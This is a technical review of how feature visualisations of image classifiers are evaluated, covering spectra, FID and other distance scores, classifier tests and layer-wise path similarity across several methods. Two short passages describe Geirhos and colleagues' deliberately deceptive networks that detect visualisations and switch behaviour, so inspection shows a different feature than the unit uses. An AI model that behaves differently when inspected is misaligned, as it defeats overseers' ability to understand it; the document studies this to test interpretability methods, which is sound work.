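The idea of combining a chosen phase with an average magnitude is much older than MACO. Oppenheim, Lim and colleagues (1979), in *Phase in Speech and Picture*, set every magnitude in a photograph to 1 and kept the phases. The picture remained recognisable, though noisy and with exaggerated edges. When they kept only the magnitudes, the result was a small bright spot on a dark background. To restore blurred photographs, they suggested combining the phases with magnitudes averaged over many images. MACO uses the same combination, with phases chosen to excite a unit.

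### Why a natural spectrum is not enough

MACO's images match the average spectrum of photographs by construction, except for any changes made by the mask or by clipping pixel values, so comparing spectra can't test how realistic they are. Even before any optimisation, the image in step 3 of the first round has exactly the right magnitudes, but its phases are random and it looks like clouds. Vision researchers make such images deliberately. *Cortical Sensitivity to Visual Features in Natural Scenes* describes one set with natural magnitudes and random phases, and another with natural phases and random magnitudes, which largely keeps the edges of the original scenes.

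Fel and colleagues' experiments on FlexiViT, a vision transformer, support the same conclusion. Removing the random crops raised the average logit from about 5 to 8, and removing the noise as well raised it to nearly 12. The images moved further from photographs on both of the paper's distance measures, although r stayed the same. The optimiser evidently excited the unit in unnatural ways by changing only the phases.

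This also explains how Zhou and colleagues could still find high-frequency artefacts in MACO's images. Fixing the magnitudes fixes the total amount of fine detail but not its location. In a photograph, the phases of many waves line up at edges, which concentrates the fine detail there and leaves areas such as sky smooth. With badly aligned phases, the same energy spreads across the image as speckle. A histogram of the differences between neighbouring pixels can reveal this. Photographs have many tiny differences and a few large ones, while random phases give a histogram close to a bell curve, even though the average squared difference is the same.

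MACO's images can also be hard to recognise. Görgün and colleagues found its class visualisations highly repetitive, and CLIP identified the intended class in only 4% to 18% of them across five networks, compared with 65% to 71% of photographs. Fel and colleagues reported much higher recognition rates with other classifiers, so the settings probably matter a good deal, but the spectrum was natural by design in both studies. The random crops may even encourage repetition, because many of them will miss a pattern that appears only once in the image.

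The magnitudes do reveal one kind of repetition, a perfectly regular tiling. *Different symmetries, different mechanisms* swapped the phases and magnitudes of regular and random patterns, and found that the structure of a perfectly regular pattern lies in its magnitudes. All the energy of such a pattern is in a few isolated waves. MACO's averaged spectrum is smooth, so it rules out a perfectly regular tiling, but it allows a motif to recur at irregular intervals.

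The same smoothness makes MACO's images too uniform as a set. A photograph of a fence has strong peaks in its spectrum, and the spectrum of a foggy field falls steeply, but every MACO image has the same magnitudes. Comparing how much the spectra vary within each set, as well as their averages, would reveal this uniformity. *Feature Accentuation* (2024), which modifies real photographs to excite a unit of InceptionV1 more strongly, takes r from each photograph instead of from an average. Its MACO images were still slightly noisier and lower in contrast than those made with other methods, which the paper attributes to the constraint being too tight for this use.

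MACO's constraint on the frequency spectrum may also be too tight for its visualisations to be faithful. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that a visualisation may have to depart from the natural spectrum to show what a network has learned, including features the network should not rely on. If a unit responds to unusually strong fine stripes, MACO can't show them at full strength.

### Colour, contrast and grid artefacts

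A greyscale spectrum doesn't show unnatural colours. In photographs, the red, green and blue values mostly rise and fall together, because changes in brightness affect all three. One can measure this by computing the 3 × 3 covariance matrix of the colour values for each set of images and comparing the two matrices. Olah and colleagues measured these correlations in the training photographs and used them to transform the colours before optimising, because the Fourier transform removes correlations between positions but not between colours.

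The spectrum includes contrast, measured as the standard deviation of the pixel values. The square of the contrast is proportional to the total power at all frequencies except zero, which represents the average brightness. A visualisation with extreme pixel values will have a higher curve at every frequency, even if its mix of coarse and fine detail is natural. Dividing each image by its contrast before the transform separates the effect of contrast from differences in that mix.

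MACO images should have slightly lower contrast than photographs, because MACO sets each frequency's magnitude to its average across photographs, and the square of an average is less than the average of the squares. If magnitudes varied between photographs as they do in random noise with a fixed spectrum, contrast would be about 11% too low. They probably vary more in real photographs, which would make the difference larger.

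Grid artefacts come from the layers that shrink the image inside a network, as Odena, Dumoulin and Olah explain in *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (2016). If a filter three pixels wide moves two pixels at a time, every second pixel falls under two positions of the filter and the others under one. In two dimensions, some pixels fall under four positions and others under one, so some receive much more of the gradient than their neighbours, regardless of the image. Several such layers produce grids of different sizes. In DeepDream, a program that exaggerates the patterns a network detects in a picture, the artefacts were severe when the network stayed in one position and weaker when it moved at each step.

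Max-pooling, which shrinks the image by keeping only the largest value in each small area, has a similar effect. Muzellec and colleagues found a checkerboard in the gradients of ResNet50 after max-pooling, and a weaker one when they replaced max-pooling with averaging. An untrained ResNet50 showed much the same trend, so it comes from the network's design rather than its training. They found a similar pattern in VGG16, even though Fel and colleagues saw no high-frequency excess in their VGG visualisations. Artefacts in the gradient evidently don't always appear in the finished image, perhaps because low-frequency weights and random shifts are enough to suppress them in VGG.

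Grids are easy to miss in the averaged curve. In a 224-pixel image, vertical stripes that repeat every four pixels add to the wave with 56 cycles across and none down. About 350 waves have a frequency close to 56, so averaging over all directions nearly removes the peak. The peak is easy to see in the two-dimensional spectrum from step 4.

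## Comparing image sets with distance scores

An image can have a natural spectrum and still show only cloud-like patterns. To compare content as well, researchers usually pass the visualisations and the photographs through a trained network, the feature extractor, which turns each image into a list of numbers called features. A distance score then measures how far apart the two sets of features are.

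### The Fréchet Inception distance

The most common distance score is the Fréchet Inception distance (FID). As *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (2022) explains, the usual extractor is Inception-V3, an ImageNet classifier, and the features are the 2,048 outputs of its second-to-last layer. For each set of images, one computes the mean of every feature, μ, and the covariance matrix, Σ, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. The score, as Berthet, Wu and colleagues (2026) write it in *MIND*, is

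FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₂Σ₁)^½),

where the subscripts stand for the two sets and tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. A lower score means more similar sets.

With only one feature, the formula reduces to (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)², where μ is the mean and σ is the standard deviation. Suppose the feature has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over the photographs, and a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2 over the visualisations. The FID is then 9 + 1 = 10. The 9 comes from the difference in means, and the 1 from the visualisations varying more than the photographs. Visualisations that vary less than the photographs also raise the score.

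Multiplying every feature by 10 leaves the images unchanged, but the means become 0 and 30, the spreads become 10 and 20, and the FID becomes 900 + 100 = 1,000. Extractors differ in the scale of their features, so FIDs from different extractors are not comparable. Görgün and colleagues scored the same MACO visualisations of ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional network, and got an FID of 370 with ResNet50's features and 63 with ConvNeXt's own. Rescaling would not make such scores comparable, because extractors also respond to different properties of an image.

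FID is zero whenever the means and covariances agree, even if the features have different distributions. A feature that is 0 for half the images and 2 for the other half has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, so FID does not distinguish it from a normally distributed feature with the same mean and standard deviation. An FID computed over many classes also does not depend on which visualisation belongs to which unit, so swapping the labels on a method's "cat" and "ambulance" images would not change its score.

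### Sample size and possible replacements

FID needs far more images than most studies of feature visualisation produce. A set of 500 images varies in at most 499 directions around its mean, so with 2,048 features there are at least 1,549 directions in which the set has no spread. The photographs vary in most of those directions, and each difference in spread adds to the score. In the one-feature formula, for example, spreads of 0 and 2 add 4. Even 500 randomly chosen photographs would therefore get a poor FID against the full collection.

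Giving every method the same number of images does not fully solve this. *Demystifying MMD GANs* (2018) describes cases where the truly closer distribution usually gets the worse score at equal sample sizes, and proves that no unbiased estimator of FID exists. Berthet and colleagues note that researchers usually compute FID from 10,000 or 50,000 images. Görgün and colleagues take about 40 seconds to make each class visualisation, so 50,000 would take more than three weeks on the same hardware.

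One replacement is the kernel Inception distance (KID). It uses a function k(x, y) that measures how similar two images' features are, and computes

average k within set 1 + average k within set 2 − 2 × average k between the sets.

If both sets come from the same distribution, the expected KID is zero at any sample size. *M3-Score* (2026), a paper on synthetic medical images, describes KID as far more reliable than FID for small sets. CMMD works the same way but uses a different similarity function and features from CLIP. Another suggestion is to keep the Fréchet distance but change the feature extractor. According to *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026), Stein and colleagues found in 2023 that Inception's features agree poorly with people's judgements of modern image generators, and they recommended DINOv2, a network trained without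 labels. *What FID Hides* (2026) lists further options, including a correction that extrapolates FID to an infinite number of images.

Berthet and colleagues propose the Monge Inception distance (MIND), which projects the features onto random directions, sorts each set's projected values, and averages the squared differences between values of the same rank. In their tests on an image generator, MIND separated generated images from real ones with about 5,000 images per set, while FID needed more than 10,000. But a kernel score like KID did about as well as MIND at ranking successive versions of the generator, so MIND's clearest advantages are speed and lower memory use.

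None of these has displaced FID. Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026), in *The FID Lottery*, attribute its dominance partly to the fact that new results can be compared with a decade of published scores. They trained 25 copies of an image generator that differed only in their random seeds, and drew ten sets of images from each. Retraining moved the FID by about 1.3% (one standard deviation), and drawing new images from the same generator moved it by about 0.4%. They advise treating differences below about 1.3% as inconclusive and reporting error bars over several training runs. Activation maximisation trains no generator, so the 1.3% doesn't carry over directly. But its random starts play a similar role to drawing new images, and scores from a few hundred images will be noisier than scores from 50,000.

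For a few hundred visualisations, KID or CMMD is therefore a better choice than FID, ideally with the score between two random samples of photographs as a baseline. But a better estimator does not settle which image properties improve the score. In *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset*, Lee and Pak (2026) varied the number of refinement steps in an image generator. More steps generally improved the images according to ImageReward, a model of human preferences, but worsened their FID against ImageNet. Across the eight settings, recall (how much of the variety of the photographs the generated images cover) explained 95% of the variance in FID, while precision (how closely individual images resemble photographs) explained 69%. The relationship between FID and image quality depended on the reference set, as it did when Lee and Pak switched to KID or to DINOv2.

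FID penalises a lack of variety, and feature visualisations are designed to leave out most of what varies between photographs. A set with one convincing picture per class could therefore still get a poor FID. Reporting precision and recall separately would show whether low variety is the reason.

### Scores for single images

Other scores apply to one visualisation at a time. The plausibility score of Fel and colleagues is the distance between a visualisation and the closest photograph of its class, measured between their activations in the network's intermediate layers. Unlike a pooled FID, it would get worse if the "cat" and "ambulance" visualisations were swapped. But a method could get a perfect score by copying a photograph, and a visualisation that resembled just one odd photograph would also score well.

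Another approach is to measure how often other classifiers recognise the intended class in the visualisations. Fel and colleagues call this the transferability score. A pattern that exploits a quirk of one network should often fail on others, although classifiers trained on the same photographs may share some quirks.

CLIP, which wasn't trained on ImageNet's labels, can also classify the visualisations. Görgün and colleagues put each class name into 80 phrases, such as "a photo of a tiger", and average CLIP's representations of those phrases. They then assign each visualisation to the class whose average is most similar to CLIP's representation of the image. For comparison, they include photographs that the network under study classifies correctly.

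An image can be easy to recognise without looking like a photograph, as a drawing of a tiger is. For one vision transformer, ViT-L-16, CLIP correctly named 68.2% of the VITAL visualisations and 64.8% of the photographs. The visualisations probably scored higher because they showed typical features of the class with less clutter, not because they were more realistic than photographs. Görgün and colleagues compare some of their images to Manet's paintings and say that none of the methods reaches photorealism.

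No-reference quality scores need no comparison photographs. NIQE, for example, measures how far an image's local contrast statistics depart from those of undistorted photographs. Such a score can detect noise and blur, but a sharp picture of the wrong animal would still score well. These scores are meant for ordinary pictures with ordinary faults, so it is unclear how well they measure the quality of feature visualisations. Neither Fel and colleagues nor Görgün and colleagues report a no-reference score.

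### MACO's benchmark

Fel and colleagues compared MACO, their method of fixing an image's frequency magnitudes and optimising only the phases, with the Fourier-based recipe of Olah and colleagues and with direct optimisation of pixels. They computed every score from 500 visualisations of class outputs. The networks were two vision transformers (FlexiViT and ViT) and one convolutional network (ResNetV2). For FID, they used Inception-V3's features to compare the visualisations with ImageNet's validation photographs. The recognition figures below are averages over six other classifiers, and Fel and colleagues reported these figures only for MACO and the Fourier-based recipe.

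| Network | Score | MACO | Fourier-based | Pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlexiViT | Nearest-neighbour distance | 1,473 | 1,815 | 1,866 |
| FlexiViT | FID | 230.7 | 250.3 | 247.1 |
| FlexiViT | Recognised by other classifiers | 81% | 40% | – |
| ViT | Nearest-neighbour distance | 1,097 | 1,817 | 1,920 |
| ViT | FID | 241.7 | 257.8 | 268.6 |
| ViT | Recognised by other classifiers | 64% | 40% | – |
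| ResNetV2 | Nearest-neighbour distance | 1,248 | 1,837 | 1,933 |
| ResNetV2 | FID | 312.7 | 318.2 | 346.4 |
| ResNetV2 | Recognised by other classifiers | 91% | 38% | – |

MACO comes first on every score, but the strength of the evidence varies. On ResNetV2, its FID is less than 2% better than that of the Fourier-based recipe. That difference may well be noise, because the scores come from only 500 images and have no error bars. The recognition rates are much more convincing, because MACO led on all six classifiers for all three networks. The nearest-neighbour distances would mean more with a baseline showing how far a new photograph is from its nearest neighbour.

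FID and recognition also rank the networks' visualisations differently. MACO's images for ResNetV2 have its worst FID, yet other classifiers recognise them most often. All six of those classifiers are convolutional, as ResNetV2 is, so they may respond to similar image features. But ResNetV2 has no such advantage with the Fourier-based images.

Fel and colleagues removed parts of MACO one after another in an ablation experiment on FlexiViT, and the results suggest that its random crops matter more for FID than its fixed magnitudes do. The full method had an FID of 211. Removing the transparency mask lowered it to 208, removing the crops as well raised it to 299, and removing the added noise too raised it to 325, with only the fixed magnitudes left. The Fourier-based recipe without its own transformations scored slightly better than this, at 313. The scores also depend heavily on the settings.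 In the main comparison, MACO's FID on the same network was 231, and this difference from the ablation is about as large as MACO's lead over the Fourier-based recipe there. The nearest-neighbour distance changed even more, from 1,473 to 572. MACO scored better than the complete Fourier-based recipe in both experiments, so the ranking seems more reliable than the individual numbers.

Fel and colleagues did not match activations, and in the ablation experiment MACO's images reached a higher average logit (5.1) than the Fourier-based ones (3.2). The higher logit probably did not improve MACO's FID, since within each method the changes that raised the logit made the FID worse.

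### VITAL and DeepInversion

VITAL, which Görgün and colleagues presented at the computer vision conference ICCV in 2025, does not maximise the unit's activation. It looks for an image whose activations in several layers are distributed like those of real photographs. For a class output, the procedure is:

1. Choose 50 photographs of the class at random and run them through the network.
2. At about five chosen layers, take each channel's activations over all positions and sort them from lowest to highest. Average the sorted lists of the 50 photographs, rank by rank.
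3. Run a random image through the network and sort its activations in the same way.
4. Average the squared differences between the two lists for every channel, and add small penalties for total variation and pixel size.
5. Change the pixels to reduce the total, and repeat from step 3 with the new image.

Suppose a channel has four positions and the photographs' averaged list is 0, 0, 2, 6. An image filled with copies of the pattern that most activates the channel might give 6, 6, 6, 6. The squared differences are 36, 36, 16 and 0, so the average penalty is 22. An image with one 6, one 2 and two zeros has no penalty, so VITAL discourages repetition. Activation maximisation would favour the repetitive image, because its average activation is 6 and the photographs' is 2.

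However, sorting discards the positions. The 6 and the 2 can be anywhere in the image, and nothing directly requires an ear to be next to an eye. This probably contributes to the errors that Görgün and colleagues report in complex scenes such as ambulances and vacuum cleaners. They also report a loss of local detail, for instance in a Persian cat, which they attribute to matching distributions.

For hidden units, VITAL uses patches that strongly activate the unit and multiplies each activation by its relevance to the unit before sorting. Layer-wise relevance propagation computes the relevance scores by dividing the unit's activation among the activations in earlier layers according to their contributions. In one example, two earlier channels had high activations, one for ears and one for the background, but only the ear channel was relevant to the unit. Without the weighting, VITAL would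 also have optimised for the background.

The class visualisations in the main comparison do not use relevance, so the weights that turn the last features into a class score are not used to make the image. The class output affects the image only through the choice of photographs. When Görgün and colleagues added relevance for "agaric", a kind of mushroom, the image concentrated on the cap and its colouring. They describe a trade-off between showing the whole object, which people find easier to understand, and showing what the network uses. The standard class images may therefore include parts of the object that barely affect the class score.

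The strongest competing method in their comparison is DeepInversion, which Yin, Molchanov and colleagues introduced in 2020. It raises the class score while keeping the features' statistics close to those of the training photographs. Many convolutional networks have batch normalisation layers, which store averages of each channel's mean and variance from training. DeepInversion generates a batch of images together and penalises differences between the batch's means and variances and the stored ones. Vision transformers normally lack these layers, so the method does not work on them. Its results also depend on batch size. When images were generated from ResNet50 in batches of 64, CLIP recognised 29.9% of them, but it recognised only 4.7% when they were generated one at a time. ResNet50 itself recognised 100% in both cases.

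### One set of images, two extractors

Görgün and colleagues made three visualisations per class with each method. Their text says that the FIDs use ResNet50's features for every network. The supplement, however, gives two FIDs for each method, and the ones in the main table come from the features of whichever network they were visualising. The results for two of their five networks show why the extractor matters:

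| Network | Images | Recognised by the network itself | FID, ResNet50 features | FID, network's own features | Recognised by CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Photographs | – | – | – | 69.1% |
| ResNet50 | VITAL | 99.9% | 58.79 | 58.79 | 66.6% |
| ResNet50 | DeepInversion | 100% | 35.76 | 35.76 | 29.9% |
| ResNet50 | MACO | 29.4% | 360.74 | 360.74 | 12.9% |
| ResNet50 | Fourier-based | 21.3% | 422.44 | 422.44 | 6.7% |
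| DenseNet121 | Photographs | – | – | – | 70.6% |
| DenseNet121 | VITAL | 99.9% | 79.40 | 0.27 | 58.7% |
| DenseNet121 | DeepInversion | 100% | 93.26 | 0.20 | 10.0% |
| DenseNet121 | MACO | 9.2% | 418.60 | 1.80 | 9.3% |
| DenseNet121 | Fourier-based | 15.5% | 409.89 | 1.63 | 4.9% |

On ResNet50, DeepInversion has a clearly better FID than VITAL, but CLIP recognises less than half as many of its images. On DenseNet121, another convolutional classifier, DeepInversion seems almost perfect when measured with the network itself, with 100% accuracy and an FID of 0.20, but CLIP recognises only 10% of its images, about as many as for MACO. That FID is low mainly because DenseNet121's features have a small scale, and even MACO's images score only 1.80.

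The choice of extractor also changes the ranking, which a change of units could not do. DeepInversion beats VITAL on DenseNet121 with the network's own features, but with ResNet50's features VITAL does better, scoring 79 to DeepInversion's 93. For ConvNeXt and the vision transformer ViT-L-32, MACO beats the Fourier-based recipe with ResNet50's features and loses to it with each network's own. For visualisations of ResNet50, the two columns are the same by definition, so the table doesn't show whether DeepInversion's lead there would hold with an outside extractor.

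The older methods' scores should be treated with caution. ResNet50 recognised only 29% of the MACO images that Görgün and colleagues had optimised for it, whereas in MACO's own benchmark each outside classifier recognised at least 82% of the images made for ResNetV2. The two tests used different networks, optimisers and image sizes. Larger images do not explain the gap, because ResNet50 recognised only 2% of the MACO images at 1,024 pixels. Some other setting may have put MACO at a disadvantage, so VITAL's true lead over it could be smaller than the table shows.

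### When a method optimises its own score

DeepInversion's good FID on DenseNet121's own features follows largely from its design. The method pulls the means and variances of the network's channels towards those of photographs, and FID compares the means and covariances of features from the same network. VITAL also benefits, because it matches the distribution of activations, and Görgün and colleagues acknowledge that FID is aligned with their objective. A good score on statistics that a method was built to match shows that the optimisation succeeded, but it is weak evidence that the images would look natural to people. DeepInversion's 100% accuracy is circular in the same way, because the method raises the class score directly.

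The effect of the number of reference photographs is another sign that FID doesn't measure recognisability. When Görgün and colleagues reduced the number of photographs VITAL used on ResNet50 from 50 to 5 per class, the FID improved from 58.8 to 40.3, but CLIP's recognition rate fell from 66.6% to 57.6%. Averaging over many photographs probably produces more typical and more uniform images. VITAL's images were at the centre of each breed's cluster in a two-dimensional map of ResNet50's features for five dog breeds. This central position helps recognition, but the lack of variety worsens the FID.

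Studies of image generators show that optimisation can improve a distance score without making images look more realistic. *AdvFD* (2026) describes a noise pattern, optimised only for FID, that improved a generator's score from 3.31 to 2.56 while adding visible high-frequency artefacts to its images. According to *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (2026), the best generators now get lower FIDs than real validation photographs, although their images are still clearly distinguishable from real ones.

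Berthet and colleagues started with 4,096 copies of one picture and adjusted each copy until the means and covariances of the set's features approached those of a real dataset. The changes were not visible, but the set's FID fell to 11% of its original value, a kernel score to 12%, and MIND to 31%. Visualisation methods also change pixels by following a network's gradients, so they could unintentionally lower these scores in the same way.

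Evaluating images with an outside model helps because an image that exploits one network's flaws may not exploit another's. CLIP's results for DenseNet121 are informative because neither VITAL nor DeepInversion used CLIP. Whether a model is an outside one depends on the method being evaluated. Fort and Whitaker optimised their images with CLIP, so using CLIP to evaluate those images would be circular. MIND would be a poor measure for VITAL if it used the studied network's features, because MIND and VITAL both compare sorted values. Fel and colleagues left methods with generative priors out of their benchmark because a model trained on photographs would get a good FID by design.

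Haouchat, Ducotterd and colleagues (2026), in *MSW*, avoid trained networks altogether. Their multi-scale sliced Wasserstein distance works on pixels:

1. Slide 24 small wave patterns over every image, at several scales and along three colour axes (brightness, red–green and blue–yellow).
2. For each combination of pattern, scale and colour, collect the responses from all positions and all images of a set into one histogram.
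3. Compare the two sets' histograms by sorting the responses, and add up the weighted squared differences.

Each image contributes thousands of responses instead of one list of features, so small sets are often enough. Haouchat and colleagues added a grey checkerboard to photographs, raising or lowering each pixel by 4% of the full brightness range. Their distance detected it reliably with 8 images per set, while CMMD needed 256 and FID 512. FID did not detect a fainter red–green checkerboard on 256-pixel images, however many images they used. Resizing the images for Inception had removed more than half of the pattern.

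This sensitivity is useful for feature visualisations, which often contain grids and fine noise. Because the distance compares whole histograms, it can also detect differences that an averaged spectrum cannot. In one test, it distinguished textures that had the same spectrum when some had more extreme values, which is roughly how photographs differ from images with random phases. It also shows which scale, frequency band or colour axis accounts for a difference. It is less sensitive to broad changes such as smooth shading, which CMMD detected with half as many images. It is least sensitive to changes of content, though it still separated nearly all pairs of object classes in a photo collection.

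### Training a classifier to tell the sets apart

One can train a classifier to separate visualisations from photographs instead of choosing a distance in advance. If it does no better than chance on new images, it has found no usable difference. Geirhos and colleagues trained such a classifier as part of another deceptive network, which used the classifier's output to switch between two behaviours. A unit in that network could respond to feathers in photographs while its visualisation showed a doughnut.

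The visualisations came from running the method of Olah and colleagues 35 times on each of InceptionV1's 1,000 class outputs and saving 15 images from each run, including intermediate ones. A small network with six convolutional layers was trained to distinguish visualisations from photographs, using 472,500 of these images and about 1.28 million photographs. The test visualisations came from class outputs that the network had not seen in training. It labelled 99.31% of them and 99.66% of the test photographs correctly, for an overall accuracy of 99.49%.

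These figures also give a lower bound on the total variation between the two distributions, the measure that runs from 0 to 1. The classifier called 99.31% of the visualisations synthetic, but only 0.34% of the photographs. The probability of being called synthetic therefore differs by about 0.99 between the two distributions, so their total variation is at least about 0.99, apart from sampling error.

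The classifier probably relied more on traces of the visualisation method than on quirks of InceptionV1. Without retraining, it was 99.19% accurate on images from a different network, a ResNet50 trained to withstand adversarial attacks. However, the test set included early steps of the optimisation, which are close to random noise and very easy to recognise, so the accuracy on finished visualisations alone could be different.

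An accuracy this close to 100% is of little use for ranking methods, since a classifier can perfectly separate each of two sets from photographs even if one looks far more natural than the other. A classifier may also pick up a difference unrelated to the visualisations, such as traces of JPEG compression that only the photographs have. FID has the same problem. Dufour and colleagues cite evidence that resizing and JPEG compression can change it by as much as the improvements claimed for new generators. The visualisations and photographs should therefore be resized and compressed in the same way before any of these comparisons. Retraining the classifier on blurred copies of both would then show how much its accuracy depends on fine detail.

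## Comparing activations layer by layer

Most distance scores compare images by the output of a single late layer. A visualisation can match photographs in that layer and still activate quite different units in earlier ones. Path similarity measures how closely the activations from two images agree in every layer of the network under study, without needing an outside feature extractor. It therefore tests whether the network processes a visualisation the way it processes a photograph.

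### The check and its scale

Geirhos and colleagues took the idea from one of their deceptive networks, in which a unit got its activation through one set of connections for photographs and through another for visualisations. They wanted to know whether ordinary networks also treat the two kinds of image differently. For a class such as "cat", the check goes as follows:

1. Make several visualisations of the class output, and collect photographs of the class that the network classifies correctly.
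2. Run every image through the network and record the activations in each layer.
3. In each layer, correlate the activations of each visualisation with those of the class's photographs, and average the results. Call this average v.
4. Do the same for pairs of photographs from the same class, which gives c, and for pairs from different classes, which gives d.
5. Compute the score (v − d)/(c − d). Photographs from different classes then score 0, and photographs from the same class score 1.

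Suppose that at one hypothetical layer, photographs from different classes correlate at 0.20, photographs from the same class correlate at 0.40, and visualisations correlate with photographs of their class at 0.22. The score is (0.22 − 0.20)/(0.40 − 0.20) = 0.10, which means the visualisations show only a tenth of the extra similarity that photographs get from belonging to the same class.

The correlation is Spearman's, which uses the rank of each activation instead of its size. Suppose four neurons output 0, 3, 1 and 8 for one image, and 1, 50, 4 and 20 for another. The ranks are 1, 3, 2, 4 and 1, 4, 2, 3, which correlate at 0.8. The 50 counts only as the highest value in its list. A visualisation that excites a whole layer more strongly than photographs do therefore doesn't get a lower correlation for it, which is useful because Geirhos and colleagues did not match activations. But if it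 drives a few channels far above the rest, the ranks change too. Pearson correlation and cosine similarity led to the same results.

The correlation also compares each channel at each position. InceptionV1's largest layer has 802,816 values, one for each of 64 channels at 112 × 112 positions. A cat on the left of one photograph and a cat on the right of another will activate the same channels in different places, which will lower the correlation between them. VITAL ignores positions, so its images could match photographs closely on its own measure and still correlate poorly with them.

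### The result on InceptionV1

Geirhos and colleagues chose ten ImageNet classes at random and made ten visualisations of each using the method of Olah and colleagues. Comparing all the validation photographs across InceptionV1's 138 layers and sub-layers would have taken about 1,800 years, so they sampled pairs of images, with at most about 1,200 comparisons of each kind per layer.

The score stayed near 0 through the first two thirds of the layers and rose in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues accept that a visualisation may have different edges and colours from a photograph. They argue that its activations should still resemble those of photographs in the layers that respond to parts of objects, and that otherwise it cannot explain how the network processes natural images.

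A score of 0 shows that the visualisations lacked what photographs of a class have in common, but their activations could still have resembled those of some photographs. Photographs of pizzas also score 0 for "cat", even though the network processes them normally.

The visualisations may also have had little to match in the early layers. Tagade and Rumbelow (*Prototype Generation*, 2023) made similar comparisons on InceptionV1 and on ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50. Through most of both networks, the correlations for the same class and for different classes were close together, and they separated sharply only near the end. Where the two baselines are close, the rescaled score magnifies small differences. For example, if the baselines were 0.29 and 0.31, a visualisation that correlated at 0.28 would score −0.5, and one at 0.32 would score 1.5. Geirhos and colleagues left out layers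 where the baselines differed by less than 0.01 and smoothed the curve over neighbouring layers. Chance is an unlikely explanation because the score was near 0 across many successive layers, but the failure in early layers is less serious than the scale makes it look.

The rise in similarity over the last third of the layers is partly due to the optimisation objective. Activation maximisation raises the class logit, which the network computes from its last layers, so the activations there have to resemble those for photographs to some extent.

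The experiment covers only one network, one visualisation method and class outputs. Geirhos and colleagues say that passing the check is necessary but not sufficient for trusting a method. Their theorem about maximising images would still apply to a method that passed. They recommend running the check on any new visualisation method, and two groups have since published methods that do well on it.

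### Feature accentuation

Hamblin and colleagues, in *Feature Accentuation*, start the optimisation from a photograph x₀ instead of from noise. They maximise

s(τ(x)) − λ‖h(τ(x)) − h(τ(x₀))‖,

where s is the unit's activation, τ is a random transformation (the same one for both images), h gives the activations of an early layer, and λ sets the price of departing from the photograph.

Hamblin and colleagues measure the departure in an early layer because a penalty on pixel differences left faint patterns all over the image. They explain this with three grey images. One is uniformly dark, one is uniformly a little lighter, and one has stripes of both shades. Measured in pixels, the striped image is closer to each uniform image than they are to each other, since it differs from each in only half of its pixels. But a person notices the stripes, and the edge detectors in a network's early layers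 respond strongly to them. A penalty in a late layer fails because late layers are insensitive to many changes in an image, so the optimiser could add new features all over the photograph while barely increasing the penalty.

For the path test, Hamblin and colleagues took 1,751 photographs that InceptionV1 classified correctly, drawn from 50 classes, and accentuated each one towards its own class. They measured similarity with Pearson correlation and left out each accentuated image's correlation with its source photograph, which would have been trivially high. On average, the accentuated images correlated more strongly with photographs of the class than those photographs did with one another, which is a score above 1 on the scale of Geirhos and colleagues. Hamblin and colleagues call such images "supernatural". Conventional visualisations again scored poorly.

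The value of λ had a large effect. With no penalty, the images' activations drifted away from those of natural images and towards those of ordinary visualisations. A strong penalty gave excellent scores in early layers but worse ones in late layers, and moderate values gave the best overall scores. The choice of layer for the penalty had only a small effect.

Much of this success comes from starting with a photograph. A program that returned the photograph unchanged would score about 1, so a good score means less here than it would for a method that starts from noise. The more informative findings are that the images stayed natural while the class logit rose, and that they stopped being natural without the penalty.

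The test also covered only the easiest case, in which the photograph already shows the target class. Hamblin and colleagues accentuated a picture of an iguana towards "school bus", one of the classes it activated least, and this changed the picture substantially. A viewer could wrongly conclude that the network had detected something bus-like in the iguana. To prevent this, they suggest hiding the parts of the image that matter little to the unit, judged against a large set of other photographs. Path similarity would not reveal the mistake, because it measures how the network processes the finished image, not whether the original contained the feature.

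### Prototype generation

Tagade and Rumbelow start from noise, as conventional methods do, and maximise a class logit. They optimise pixels directly instead of frequencies, and penalise large differences between neighbouring pixels. Before the main optimisation, they adjust the random image until the network gives every class about the same score. They transform the image much more drastically at each step than Olah and colleagues do, rescaling it by up to 30%, rotating it by up to 180 degrees, and shifting it by up to half its width.

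The paper compares the activations of each finished image, or "prototype", with the average activations of 100 photographs of its class. It then compares individual photographs with the same average. The table gives the mean Spearman correlations over all layers and 11 classes, and its last column shows those means after the rescaling.

| Network | Prototypes | Photographs of the same class | Photographs of other classes | Rescaled score of prototypes |
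|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 1.4 |
| InceptionV1 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 1.6 |

The prototypes did better than photographs of the class, although the reported spreads, between 0.05 and 0.07, are about as large as the difference between the two. Tagade and Rumbelow had set a stricter criterion, that a prototype should be closer to the average than any single photograph. They report that the prototypes met it in 38 of ResNet-18's 67 layers and 147 of InceptionV1's 224.

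Three examples suggest how much the prototypes improve on the older recipe of Olah and colleagues. In ResNet-18, the prototypes for "mosquito net", "Alaskan malamute" and "flute" had average correlations of 0.61, 0.53 and 0.54, while visualisations made with the older recipe had 0.33, 0.22 and 0.31. The older recipe's figures are all below the 0.41 for photographs of other classes, so their rescaled scores would be negative. If these examples are typical, the older recipe does worse on ResNet-18 than its result near 0 on InceptionV1 suggests.

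Tagade and Rumbelow used path similarity to choose the random transformations. They tried 125 combinations on ResNet-18's "goldfish" class and kept the one with the highest correlation, 0.564. This makes the score less independent as evidence, but the circularity is mild. Goldfish was not among the 11 test classes, the fifth-best combination reached 0.560, and the prototypes scored at least as well on InceptionV1, which they had not used to choose the transformations.

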